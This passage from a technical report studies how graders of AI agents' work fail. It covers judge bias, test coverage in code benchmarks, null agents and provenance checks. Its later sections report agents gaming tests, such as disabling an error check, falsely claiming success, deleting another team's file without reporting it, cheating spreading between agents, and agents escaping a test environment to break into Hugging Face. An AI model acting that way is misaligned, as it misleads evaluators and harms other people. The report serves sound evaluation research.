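Ravideshik and Kejriwal also reversed the displayed decision without changing the evidence. With the eight-step prompt, the score moved by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, and most often for Claude, the strongest judge. They call the tendency to justify a displayed decision "anchor bias", but acknowledge that a good judge should change its score when a correct decision becomes incorrect. The scores moved toward the new label in 17% to 65% of pairs, depending on the test. A judge that followed the evidence would move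 its score that way in at most about half of pairs, and only three of the 15 tests were above that level. The reversals therefore show that the label affects the score, but not that it usually misleads the judge.

The alignment systems were so accurate on DBpedia and YAGO that a sample of 250 "match" decisions probably contained only 7 to 13 errors, so the extreme figures of 0.12 and 0.87 are unreliable. The "non-match" pairs were random, so most were probably easy to tell apart, unlike two drafts of a payment schedule. Hiding the decision also changed the task from checking to predicting, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the missing label.

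The judges agreed with people more than the main test might suggest. The two researchers independently scored 102 pairs, including some harder non-matches, and reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.902. Agreement with their combined scores was 0.871 for Claude, 0.812 for GPT-4o and 0.743 for GPT-4o mini.

The judges relied heavily on names in the medical data. Replacing the names of matching entries with anonymous ones lowered the scores of 61% to 69% of the pairs by more than 2 points in six of the nine tests. Names can also mislead a model. One that didn't see the other system's decision matched the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with the film series of the same name, with a confidence of 8 out of 10. A grader could similarly confuse one version of a report with the whole family of artifacts it belongs to.

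For agent grading, the comparable label is the agent's own statement about which file is final. A cautious design would ask the judge to identify the file before seeing that statement, and would send any disagreement to review. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's results make this a reasonable precaution, but they didn't test it on agents' files.

### When the agent wants a match

An agent may learn what a grader looks for, especially if its training rewards a match, whereas birth records aren't written to resemble marriage records. In the payments example, a file at the requested path is strong evidence because only 5% of non-matching files agree on that clue. If agents learn to put some file there whether or not they have done the work, u could rise from 0.05 to 0.8, the same as m, and the clue's true weight would fall from 4 to 0. A grader that still used the old value of u would keep adding 4 points.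 The designer therefore has to re-estimate u as agents change.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the work is good. The example can obscure this because it uses the corrected amount to find the file. Suppose an agent doesn't know the right amount and leaves ten schedules with different figures, one of which is the correct 9,150. A grader that picks the file containing 9,150 and then checks for 9,150 will pass the agent, although the client couldn't tell which schedule to use.

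Leaving the amount out of the matching step avoids this circularity, but it lowers the corrected schedule's weight to −0.6 and raises the old draft's to 5.7, so the grader links the old draft without review. The designer needs other clues to identify the current version, such as the record of edits, the client's messages, or which file the client's payment program reads.

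## How far may a correct artifact differ from the reference, and how often do graders get this wrong?

A grader that has the current requirement and the right version of the artifact still has to decide whether that version is good enough. The artifact may differ from the reference in any way the request leaves open, but graders often misjudge which differences the request allows.

The reference is one of the outcomes that meet the request. A grader that accepts only exact copies of it never accepts an incorrect outcome, provided the reference is right, but it rejects every other correct one. A grader that runs tests instead accepts any outcome that passes them. In practice, it usually accepts some incorrect outcomes (false accepts) because the tests check only part of what the client wants. It may also reject some correct outcomes (false rejects) because the tests require details that nobody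 asked for.

Adding tests can't fix both problems. If an artifact has to pass every test, each new test either shrinks A or leaves it unchanged. So for a fixed set of artifacts, α can't rise and β can't fall. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about patches (sets of changes to a program) in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. Their audit, from November 2026, covers 33 studies of how graders judge patches.

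Requiring the artifact to match the reference exactly is too strict for code. In a 2019 study by Shangwen Wang's team, cited by Wu and colleagues, 45 of 177 correct patches written by automatic repair tools differed in syntax from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program. A grader that required the same code would have rejected about a quarter of these correct patches. Agents may match the developer even less often. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) closely examined 133 agent patches that had passed their tests and found that only 15 were the same as the developer's apart from comments.

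### What can a passing test show?

Three kinds of test are common in grading code:

- A reproduction test fails on the original program and passes with the reference fix. If it passes with the agent's patch, the patch fixes the particular case in the test. Other inputs may still trigger the bug.
- A regression test passes both before and after the reference fix. It shows that something that used to work still does.
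- A differential test runs the agent's version and the reference on the same input and compares the results. It can show that they behave differently, but not which of them is right or whether the difference matters.

SWE-bench Verified uses the first two kinds, and a patch can easily pass one and fail the other. In one task, the agent had to make the web framework Django write session data in an older format. The patch passed the selected tests but failed a test in another file that checked whether Django could read the old format.

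A test that distinguishes the broken program from the repaired one may still be poor at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest benchmark runs model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. With the best configuration, the tests failed on the original program and passed with the reference for 59.29% of tasks. For only 9.21% of tasks, the tests also accepted every sampled patch labeled correct and rejected every one labeled incorrect.

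The second figure is low partly because one mistake is enough to fail a task. A set of tests that had an independent 95% chance of judging each patch correctly would judge all 50 patches correctly only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so they include any errors those tests make.

### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues tested how often SWE-bench Verified accepts bad patches. Its grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. The team took 877 patches that three coding agents had written and the grader had passed, then ran all the other available test files on them. Ignoring failures about coding conventions, such as stray spaces, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

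The developers' tests don't cover everything either, so the team built a tool called PatchDiff to search for further differences from the reference:

1. PatchDiff traces which functions lead to the changed code and keeps those that the developers' tests call directly.
2. For up to ten of these functions, it shows both patches and the relevant code to GPT-4o mini and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
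3. If a set of tests doesn't separate the patches and some of the tests fail with both, the model gets two rounds to repair them.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The wider developer tests had flagged only 45 of these, and they also flagged 23 patches in which PatchDiff found no differences. Neither method flagged the remaining 594, but that doesn't show they are correct. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even then, and a stronger one might find more differences.

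### Why a difference is not yet an error

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the bug, but SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, which the developer's version still rejects. Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches broke something else in this way. Six fixed the bug only for some inputs, three made harmful changes unrelated to the bug, and two contained plain coding errors.

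In two of the four correct cases, the developer's patch included a change that wasn't needed to fix the bug, and the agent left it out. In the other two, the model wrote a test with an invalid input, for which the program has no defined behavior.

In one of the uncertain cases, users of the plotting library Matplotlib got an error when they tried to save certain figures in Python's pickle format. The developer's patch and the agent's patch both fixed the error, but only the developer's keeps a figure's canvas (the object that draws it) available after the figure is reloaded. The bug report doesn't mention the canvas, so neither the agent nor a reviewer could tell from it which behavior the users needed.

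The number of accepted patches that were wrong therefore depends on these uncertain cases. In the sample, 22 of the 77 differing patches were judged incorrect. If that rate holds for all 260 differing patches, about 74 are incorrect. Adding the 23 that failed only the wider tests gives about 97 of the 877 accepted patches, or 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that accepting incorrect patches inflated the agents' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in their abstract). If all the uncertain patches are incorrect too, the total rises to about 269, or 31%.

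These are shares of accepted patches, whereas α is the share of bad outcomes that the grader accepts. The three agents attempted 500 tasks each, so the grader rejected 1,500 − 877 = 623 attempts. If all those rejections were correct, α was 97/(97 + 623), or about 13%. Counting the uncertain patches as incorrect raises α to 269/(269 + 623), or about 30%. Both figures assume that the 594 unflagged patches are correct.

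The inspection also showed that graders should look for extra changes in the agent's patch. The difference came from extra changes in 21 of the 77 cases, and from missing changes in only four. Extra changes can be useful, for example when they handle an input that the developer overlooked, but they also caused eight of the 22 certain errors.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

Another way to judge a patch is to ask the people who maintain the program. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by agents. The three projects are among the 12 in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests while 31 had failed. The maintainers either agreed to merge each patch or requested changes, and they weren't told whether a person or an agent had written it.

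The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. A maintainer's decision is evidently not a perfect standard, so the experimenters divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted merge rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

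Not all of these patches should count as false accepts. Some didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether such a patch fails depends on the requirement in force. A request to fix a bug in someone's project arguably includes following its conventions, but the bug reports didn't state them.

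The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 of the bugs, and for only one bug (3.7%) would they have merged a patch the tests had rejected. With so few cases, the true share could easily be above 10%.

The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for the agents of late 2026. The setting was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. Most importantly, the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the agents could have achieved with feedback.

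### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks found mostly the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults in the tests or description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

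In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the agent had to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check anything.

In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, a developer fixed three bugs in SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

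OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of those tasks were faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates to July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken, mainly in four ways:

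- Overly strict tests require details that the task doesn't specify. They cause false rejects.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. They also cause false rejects.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so they cause false accepts. One task asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address.
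- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. An agent that follows the instruction fails, and one that ignores it could pass.

Sometimes the reference itself is wrong. Another SWE-Bench Pro task uses a version of a program in which the "is not one of" rule had a bug that made it behave like the "is one of" rule. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return true. The test requires false, so the grader rejects correct code and accepts code with the bug.

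False accepts seem to be the smaller problem in OpenAI's audit. The engineers judged low-coverage tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. But the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include incomplete solutions that passed. When someone instead used Claude to review 100 randomly chosen tasks, lenient tests were the most common problem.

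Agents can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some of those passes may be false accepts, while others may come from agents that guessed or remembered the hidden details. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check.

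*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of hidden details in SWE-Milestone, where software tasks build on one another. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, at least one test relies on a name or path that the agent is never told and couldn't infer. Parts of the program with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. The affected parts might have been harder for other reasons, so Ding also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution in each of 128 cases. The tests stopped compiling in 126 of them.

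How the designers wrote the task seems to matter a great deal. In four other benchmarks, Ding found hidden dependencies in at least a third of the tasks where the specification was a set of release notes or a model's summary, but in almost none where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

### Five kinds of evidence behind a verdict

Wu and colleagues propose that evaluators record five things about every verdict on a patch. Their examples show how each can go wrong:

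- Test provenance and exposure covers who wrote the tests and what the agent saw of them. In an experiment with 449 tasks, 50 of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by a model but failed the hidden ones. After the agent had revised its work using the visible tests, this happened with 64 of 251, so the share rose from 21.8% to 25.5%.
- Behavioral scope means which functions and inputs the tests cover. A test can run a changed line of code without checking whether its result is right.
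- Oracle basis and dependence is about where the expected results come from. If one model writes both the patch and the test, it may misread the request in the same way twice.
- Execution integrity means that the tests really ran and the grader read their output correctly. Fixing only the program that reads the test logs changed the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.
- Label adjudication covers who decided whether the patch was correct and what happened when reviewers disagreed. In one study, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

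This checklist doesn't produce an overall score, and strong evidence of one kind doesn't make up for weak evidence of another. Wu and colleagues haven't tested whether different reviewers would complete it the same way.

The audit also shows that tests and human labels can be used to check each other. In an older set of 638 patches, people had labeled 257 as correct. New tests found differences from the reference in 16 of these. Ten of the 16 were actually incorrect, and the other six were false alarms.

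A team that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified reviewed its work and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests depended on how the reference patch happened to behave. It revised or removed those tests. The stronger tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of these rejections may be wrong if the remaining tests still check for more than the task requires.

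### Tables and numbers

The audits above cover only code, so they give no error rates for data or documents. Graders make the same two errors there, though, and still have to decide which differences the request allows.

If the client didn't ask for a particular row order, the grader can ignore the order, but it should still count repeated rows. Suppose a supplier sent two separate invoices for 500 on the same day. A grader that compares only the distinct rows won't detect that the agent dropped one.

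Column names matter if a program reads them. If only people will read the table, "Supplier" and "Vendor name" may both be fine. But a grader that matches renamed columns by their values can match "amount due" to "amount paid", because the two columns hold the same values when everyone has paid in full.

For numbers, a common rule is to accept a value x if it is close enough to the reference r:

|x − r| ≤ max(a, b|r|)

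Here a is an absolute tolerance and b is a relative one. With a = 0.005 and b = 0, the CORE-Bench grader would have accepted 96.12 in place of 96.124991. But a tolerance that suits one number can be too loose for another. In the invented payments example, the outdated amount of 9,400 is 2.7% above the correct 9,150, so a relative tolerance of 5% would let it pass. When the client states an exact payment, the tolerance should be zero. For a measurement or a simulation, it should reflect the expected error.

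The grader also shouldn't derive the tolerance from the agent's result. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026), which describes a system where an AI agent runs scientific computations on university computers, reports this mistake in a checker for a heat simulation. The team planted ten defects to test the checker, which caught six. Three of the misses were faults in the test setup. In the fourth, the program had silently switched to less precise arithmetic, and the checker had loosened its tolerance to match. Once the team set the required precision in advance, the checker caught all ten.

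Exact equality can be the right standard when the client wants the same results by a different method. Liu and colleagues had an agent speed up a published simulation of landslides and similar flows, and required its output to match the original's bit for bit. The agent traced some differences that looked like harmless rounding to two errors in the original program. One error erased parts of the advancing flow, leaving 13% fewer wet cells after two simulated minutes. A loose tolerance might have hidden some of these differences.

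The original program had errors that a perfect copy would have kept, so the team repaired it first and used the repaired version as the reference for the faster one. To keep the results exactly equal, they also gave up a compiler setting that made the program about 27% faster but changed how it rounded its results. A client who needed only two decimal places might have preferred the speed.

### Queries that agree by accident

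When an agent writes a database query, a grader can run it and compare the result with that of a reference query. This allows for different wording, but the results can match by accident. Suppose a client wants a list of customers with more than three unpaid invoices, and the agent's query finds those with three or more. If no customer in the test database has exactly three, both queries return the same list.

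Two queries are equivalent only if they agree on every database the client could have. A grader can test more databases, and if a wrong query had an independent 20% chance of matching on each one, it would match on all of three only 0.8% of the time. But the chances aren't independent if the databases all lack the same case. If none has a customer with exactly three unpaid invoices, three databases are no better than one at catching a query that mishandles such customers, so it helps to add these borderline cases on purpose.

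Empty results are especially weak evidence that a query is correct. If a supplier has no overdue invoices, a correct query returns nothing, and so does one that misspells the supplier's name.

A correct query can also give a different result from the reference. If the client asks for the five largest suppliers and two are tied for fifth place, either one may complete the list. A grader that compares results only with the reference will reject a list that includes the supplier the reference left out.

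### Reports and rubrics

A request for a report can be answered correctly in many more ways than a request for a query. Rubrics are meant to allow for this, but someone who writes a rubric with one good answer in mind can turn that answer into a requirement. Suppose a company asks how to cut its delivery costs by 10%, and an expert's report recommends closing a warehouse. If the rubric then requires that recommendation, a report that shows how to save the same amount by changing carriers will lose credit.

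The opposite mistake is to write a criterion so broad that any suggestion passes. "Recommends a way to reduce costs" would accept a plan that saves 1%. A better criterion would check whether the recommended changes save the requested 10% and whether the calculation supports that figure. As in DeliverBench, agreement between experts and the model wouldn't reveal a flaw in the criteria they share.

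Searching a document for particular words is also unreliable, because the words may appear in a warning. ASCEND's tool for checking proposed computing jobs for forbidden actions wrongly denied three of 14 legitimate requests. In all three, the forbidden words appeared only in a comment or a description of what not to do. A grader that searches a report for "close the warehouse" would likewise match a section that argues against closing it.

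### A false advantage of forty points

Liu and colleagues also found a grader that was stricter with one format than with another. They had an agent prepare computing jobs either by filling in ASCEND's structured job specification or by writing ordinary shell scripts, with the same model and documentation in both cases. The agent made two attempts at each of five tasks in each format.

The first version of the grader passed all ten of ASCEND's attempts but only six of the ten with scripts. The grader itself caused this forty-point gap. A job specification states a file path directly, while a script may store part of the path in a variable and use it several lines later. The grader has to work out the variable's value, and it should do so separately for each file. If two scripts use a variable called OUT for different folders, a grader that mixes up the files can mistakenly report that a job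 writes to the wrong place.

The team corrected the grader five times. Each correction removed a fault that had counted against scripts but had not affected job specifications. After the team restricted each variable to its own file and regraded the saved work, four failures became passes, and both arrangements scored ten out of ten.

According to the corrected verdicts, all 20 submissions were good, so the grader's false reject rate, β, had been 40% for scripts and 0% for job specifications. The overall β of 20% would not have shown this difference, and checking the grader only on job specifications would have found no false rejects.

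Liu and colleagues then tried the corrected grader on 17 other examples. It rejected all 11 known to be bad and accepted five of the six good ones, wrongly rejecting a README file that described forbidden actions. They acknowledge that they corrected the grader after seeing the agents' work, so it may still misjudge scripts written in another style. The tied result also doesn't prove that the two arrangements are equally good, because with ten successes out of ten, the true success rate could be as low as 72%.

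## How can an agent be credited for work it did not do?

A grader can correctly find that the right version meets the right requirement and still give an agent credit it hasn't earned. Suppose one of the client's employees in the invented payments example had saved a correct payments.csv before the agent started. The grader would pass the agent no matter what the agent did.

There are four main ways for this to happen:

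- The correct artifact or state existed before the task began.
- The agent copied the answer from a source that the task didn't allow.
- The agent typed in the answer without computing it.
- The agent reported work that doesn't exist, and the grader believed the report.

In the first three cases, the outcome may meet the request, so the pass isn't necessarily a false accept. But evaluators usually want a score to predict how the agent will do on other tasks, where the answer won't already be available. For that purpose, credit has to depend on where the work came from as well as on the outcome.

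### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench is the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

The empty agent passed because some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk about this work, Zhu gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that the rules forbid a refund, and refuses, which should leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so a grader that checks only the final state passes both.

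This makes other agents' scores hard to interpret too. If the empty agent passes 38 of 100 tasks, an agent that scores 35 may have passed 35 of the 62 tasks that require a change, or about 56%, and wrongly changed the database in the other 38. Or it may have passed none of the 62. Subtracting 38 from every score wouldn't help, because an agent that tries to do the work can fail tasks that the empty agent passes.

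A grader should therefore compare the final state with both the starting state and the reference. If the starting state already matches the reference, the grader needs other evidence, such as whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't give a refund. Designers can find these tasks by running an agent that does nothing, called a null agent, before they test real agents.

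In SWE-bench Verified, a null agent, which changes nothing, fails the reproduction tests but would pass if graded on the regression tests alone. Rubrics for editing tasks also credit a null agent if they include many criteria about leaving things unchanged, since it meets all of those criteria.

Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, the requirement that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. They distinguish it from outcome validity, the requirement that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

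### Answers the agent found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations in 2025 and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic check without doing the task.

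Contamination occurred on SWE-bench Verified because it uses real bugs that developers fixed long ago. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the program that contained the fix. The fix may work, but the result is weak evidence of how o3 would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the same 498 tasks by gaming the tests. In one, it was supposed to correct the data that triggered an error, but instead disabled the check that reported the error. This was a false accept, because the bug was still there.

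These models are now more than a year old. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The evaluators also made some of the mistakes themselves, such as when CAISI accidentally left one answer in a configuration file that the agents could read.

### Four checks on a recorded score

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined passes that benchmarks had already recorded. It used all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which uses scripts to grade long professional tasks against experts' references. Its method leaves the recorded score unchanged and adds four checks.

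The first check runs the benchmark's own grader again on the files the agent saved. To show what a failure means, a language model also sorts the grader's requirements into three types, with a majority of three votes deciding:

- Critical requirements protect the deliverable itself. They include a correct value or a file that the task asks for.
- Procedural requirements concern the method, such as using a particular simulation program.
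- Administrative requirements concern packaging that the task didn't specify. The work may be correct even if the grader can't read it.

If several requirements fail, the most serious type determines the verdict. A wrong answer can't pass as a formatting slip this way.

The second check traces where the answer came from. It uses the reference, which the agent never saw, to identify the answer values in the agent's files. It then looks for each value in the output of programs the agent ran, the material the agent received, and the text the agent typed. If a correct value appears in neither the program output nor the material received, a model judges whether the agent made it up. The judge first considers whether the task required any computation, and a finding that the agent made up the value requires two of three votes.

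In the third check, a program compares any claim of success in the agent's final message with the new grading result. Using the new result helps separate false claims from grading errors. If the grader can't run again, the claim stays unconfirmed.

The fourth check tests whether a result is stable across repeated runs. It uses five more runs of the agent on Agents' Last Exam and five public runs on Terminal-Bench, excluding any that failed because of the test equipment. A result is stable if all the remaining runs fall in the same band. The bands are pass, partial and fail on Agents' Last Exam, and pass and fail on Terminal-Bench.

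### Right values under the wrong name

The first check also looks for work that the grader wrongly rejected. Suppose an agent computes the right values and saves them as result.csv, but the grader expects results.csv. Running the grader again gives the same zero, so repetition can't reveal the error. Sediqin and colleagues would overturn such a failure if all of these conditions hold:

- The failure is administrative.
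- The task didn't state the required format.
- The values match the reference.
- The agent made no confirmed false claim.

If the task had named results.csv, the requirement would be critical and the result would still be a failure. The same applies to payments.csv, which the client named. The last condition is more questionable, because a false statement by the agent doesn't make correct values wrong. An evaluator could report the false statement and the correct values separately.

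None of the recorded failures met all the conditions. On Agents' Last Exam, every candidate had values that differed from the reference, so the file-name case remains hypothetical there. The new grading did directly reverse one or two failures for each of the five agents in the main study.

### How many passes survived?

Five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, recorded a total of 84 passes on 50 Agents' Last Exam tasks. On Terminal-Bench, five agents recorded 180 passes. The table shows how many of these passes remained as Sediqin and colleagues added checks.

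| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Confirmed by the new grading | 50 | 156 |
| Also stable over repeated runs | 34 | 90 |
| Also cleared the checks on provenance and claims | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks with mixed results. On Agents' Last Exam, the new grading and the provenance check removed more passes than instability did.

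Agents may have earned some of the other 77.4% of passes on Agents' Last Exam. Ten of the 84 passes failed the first check automatically because their graders couldn't run offline. An agent may also have done the work honestly in the recorded run and failed when it tried again. That makes the score a poor guide to future performance, but it doesn't mean the agent was credited for work it didn't do.

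The provenance check found that the agent hadn't earned the answer in 22 of the 84 passes, or about 26%. These included one of Claude Opus 5's 20 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18. Another nine passes failed the check because there was no usable evidence.

Even these 22 cases don't show that the agent intended to cheat. Most convictions in the study involved correct values with no visible source, and an invented value would rarely match a reference the agent hadn't seen. The agent may have remembered the value, or worked it out in reasoning that left no record. Sediqin and colleagues therefore say the verdict means only that there is no traceable computation. They checked by hand all 63 convictions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol across the 97 tasks they could regrade, and all held up by this definition.

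Passing the check doesn't prove that the agent did the work, because the check can also miss made-up values. When the researchers planted values with no source in runs that had passed, the check flagged 36 of 38. But when executed code wrote the planted value, it flagged only 2 of 45, because the value then looked like the result of a computation.

Another weakness of the stability check is that it compares the repeats only with each other, not with the recorded result. It therefore counted one of the 19 trusted passes as stable even though the recorded score was 1.0 and the agent scored 0 in all five repeats. Requiring the repeats to match the recorded result too would leave 18 passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results also differed between two sets of runs. Its score changed band on 46% of the 50 tasks in one set and on 25.3% of 87 tasks, including those 50, in the other.

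### When the work exists only in the report

An agent can also get credit for work it falsely claims to have done, if the grader relies on the transcript. Advani tested whether five model judges, each with five different prompts, could detect such claims in tau2-bench, using a sample of the 616 cases that phrase matching had identified.

The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. It did about as well, at 0.632, when given that message and the full task specification.

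The judges often mistook confidence for success. When they compared false successes with failures that the agent admitted, they usually rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed, although both had failed. Confident closing messages misled the judges much as stale evidence misled the judge in DRAFT-Bench. On AppWorld, where agents left no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, and their best AUROC was 0.54.

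Advani reports that when people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, a simple classifier trained on word patterns finds 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

These two figures come from tests with different mixtures of runs. Only about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in its test could therefore have found only about a fifth of the false successes. But a rough correction for this difference raises the share of false successes the judge finds only to about 15%. It also lowers the share of the judge's flags that are correct from the reported 58% to about 10%, compared with half for the classifier.

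The classifier can't replace inspecting the outcome either. Its AUROC fell from about 0.83 on new tasks to below 0.70 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, and the judges had the same problem. All five judges are old models, so current ones may do better.

Newer agents seem to make fewer false claims of success. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reported success in 47.1% of its failed runs, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Only the drop between the GPT models is clearly larger than chance would explain, and even the lower rates are too high for a grader to rely on an agent's own report.

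### How often do agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures for four recent models with figures for four others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

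| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than unearned credit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It did so in a way that wasn't allowed, by deleting a large file that another team was still using and not filing a report.

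The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts by all five models examined in its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. AISI used a model to search the transcripts and treats the results as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published scores.

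The same agent's rates can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs in AISI's tests. The Trust Layer study found answers with no traceable computation in 50.5% of the agent's tasks on Agents' Last Exam and 6.1% on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench tasks often require code, which leaves fewer answer values to trace, so the lower rate may not mean the agent behaved better.

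Whether an agent cheats also depends on its instructions and on the other agents in the workspace. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On shared projects, a grader may therefore find the same unearned solution in several agents' work.

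Measuring cheating is difficult because human reviewers and model judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by adding loopholes to the tasks in advance, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts the use of those loopholes, but agents may find others.

Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

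### Gaming, confusion or a faulty task?

The same unearned pass can have different causes. An agent may know a shortcut is against the rules and take it anyway, it may think the shortcut is allowed, or the task may reward the wrong behavior. The null agent on τ-bench had no intentions, so its passes were due entirely to flaws in the tasks.

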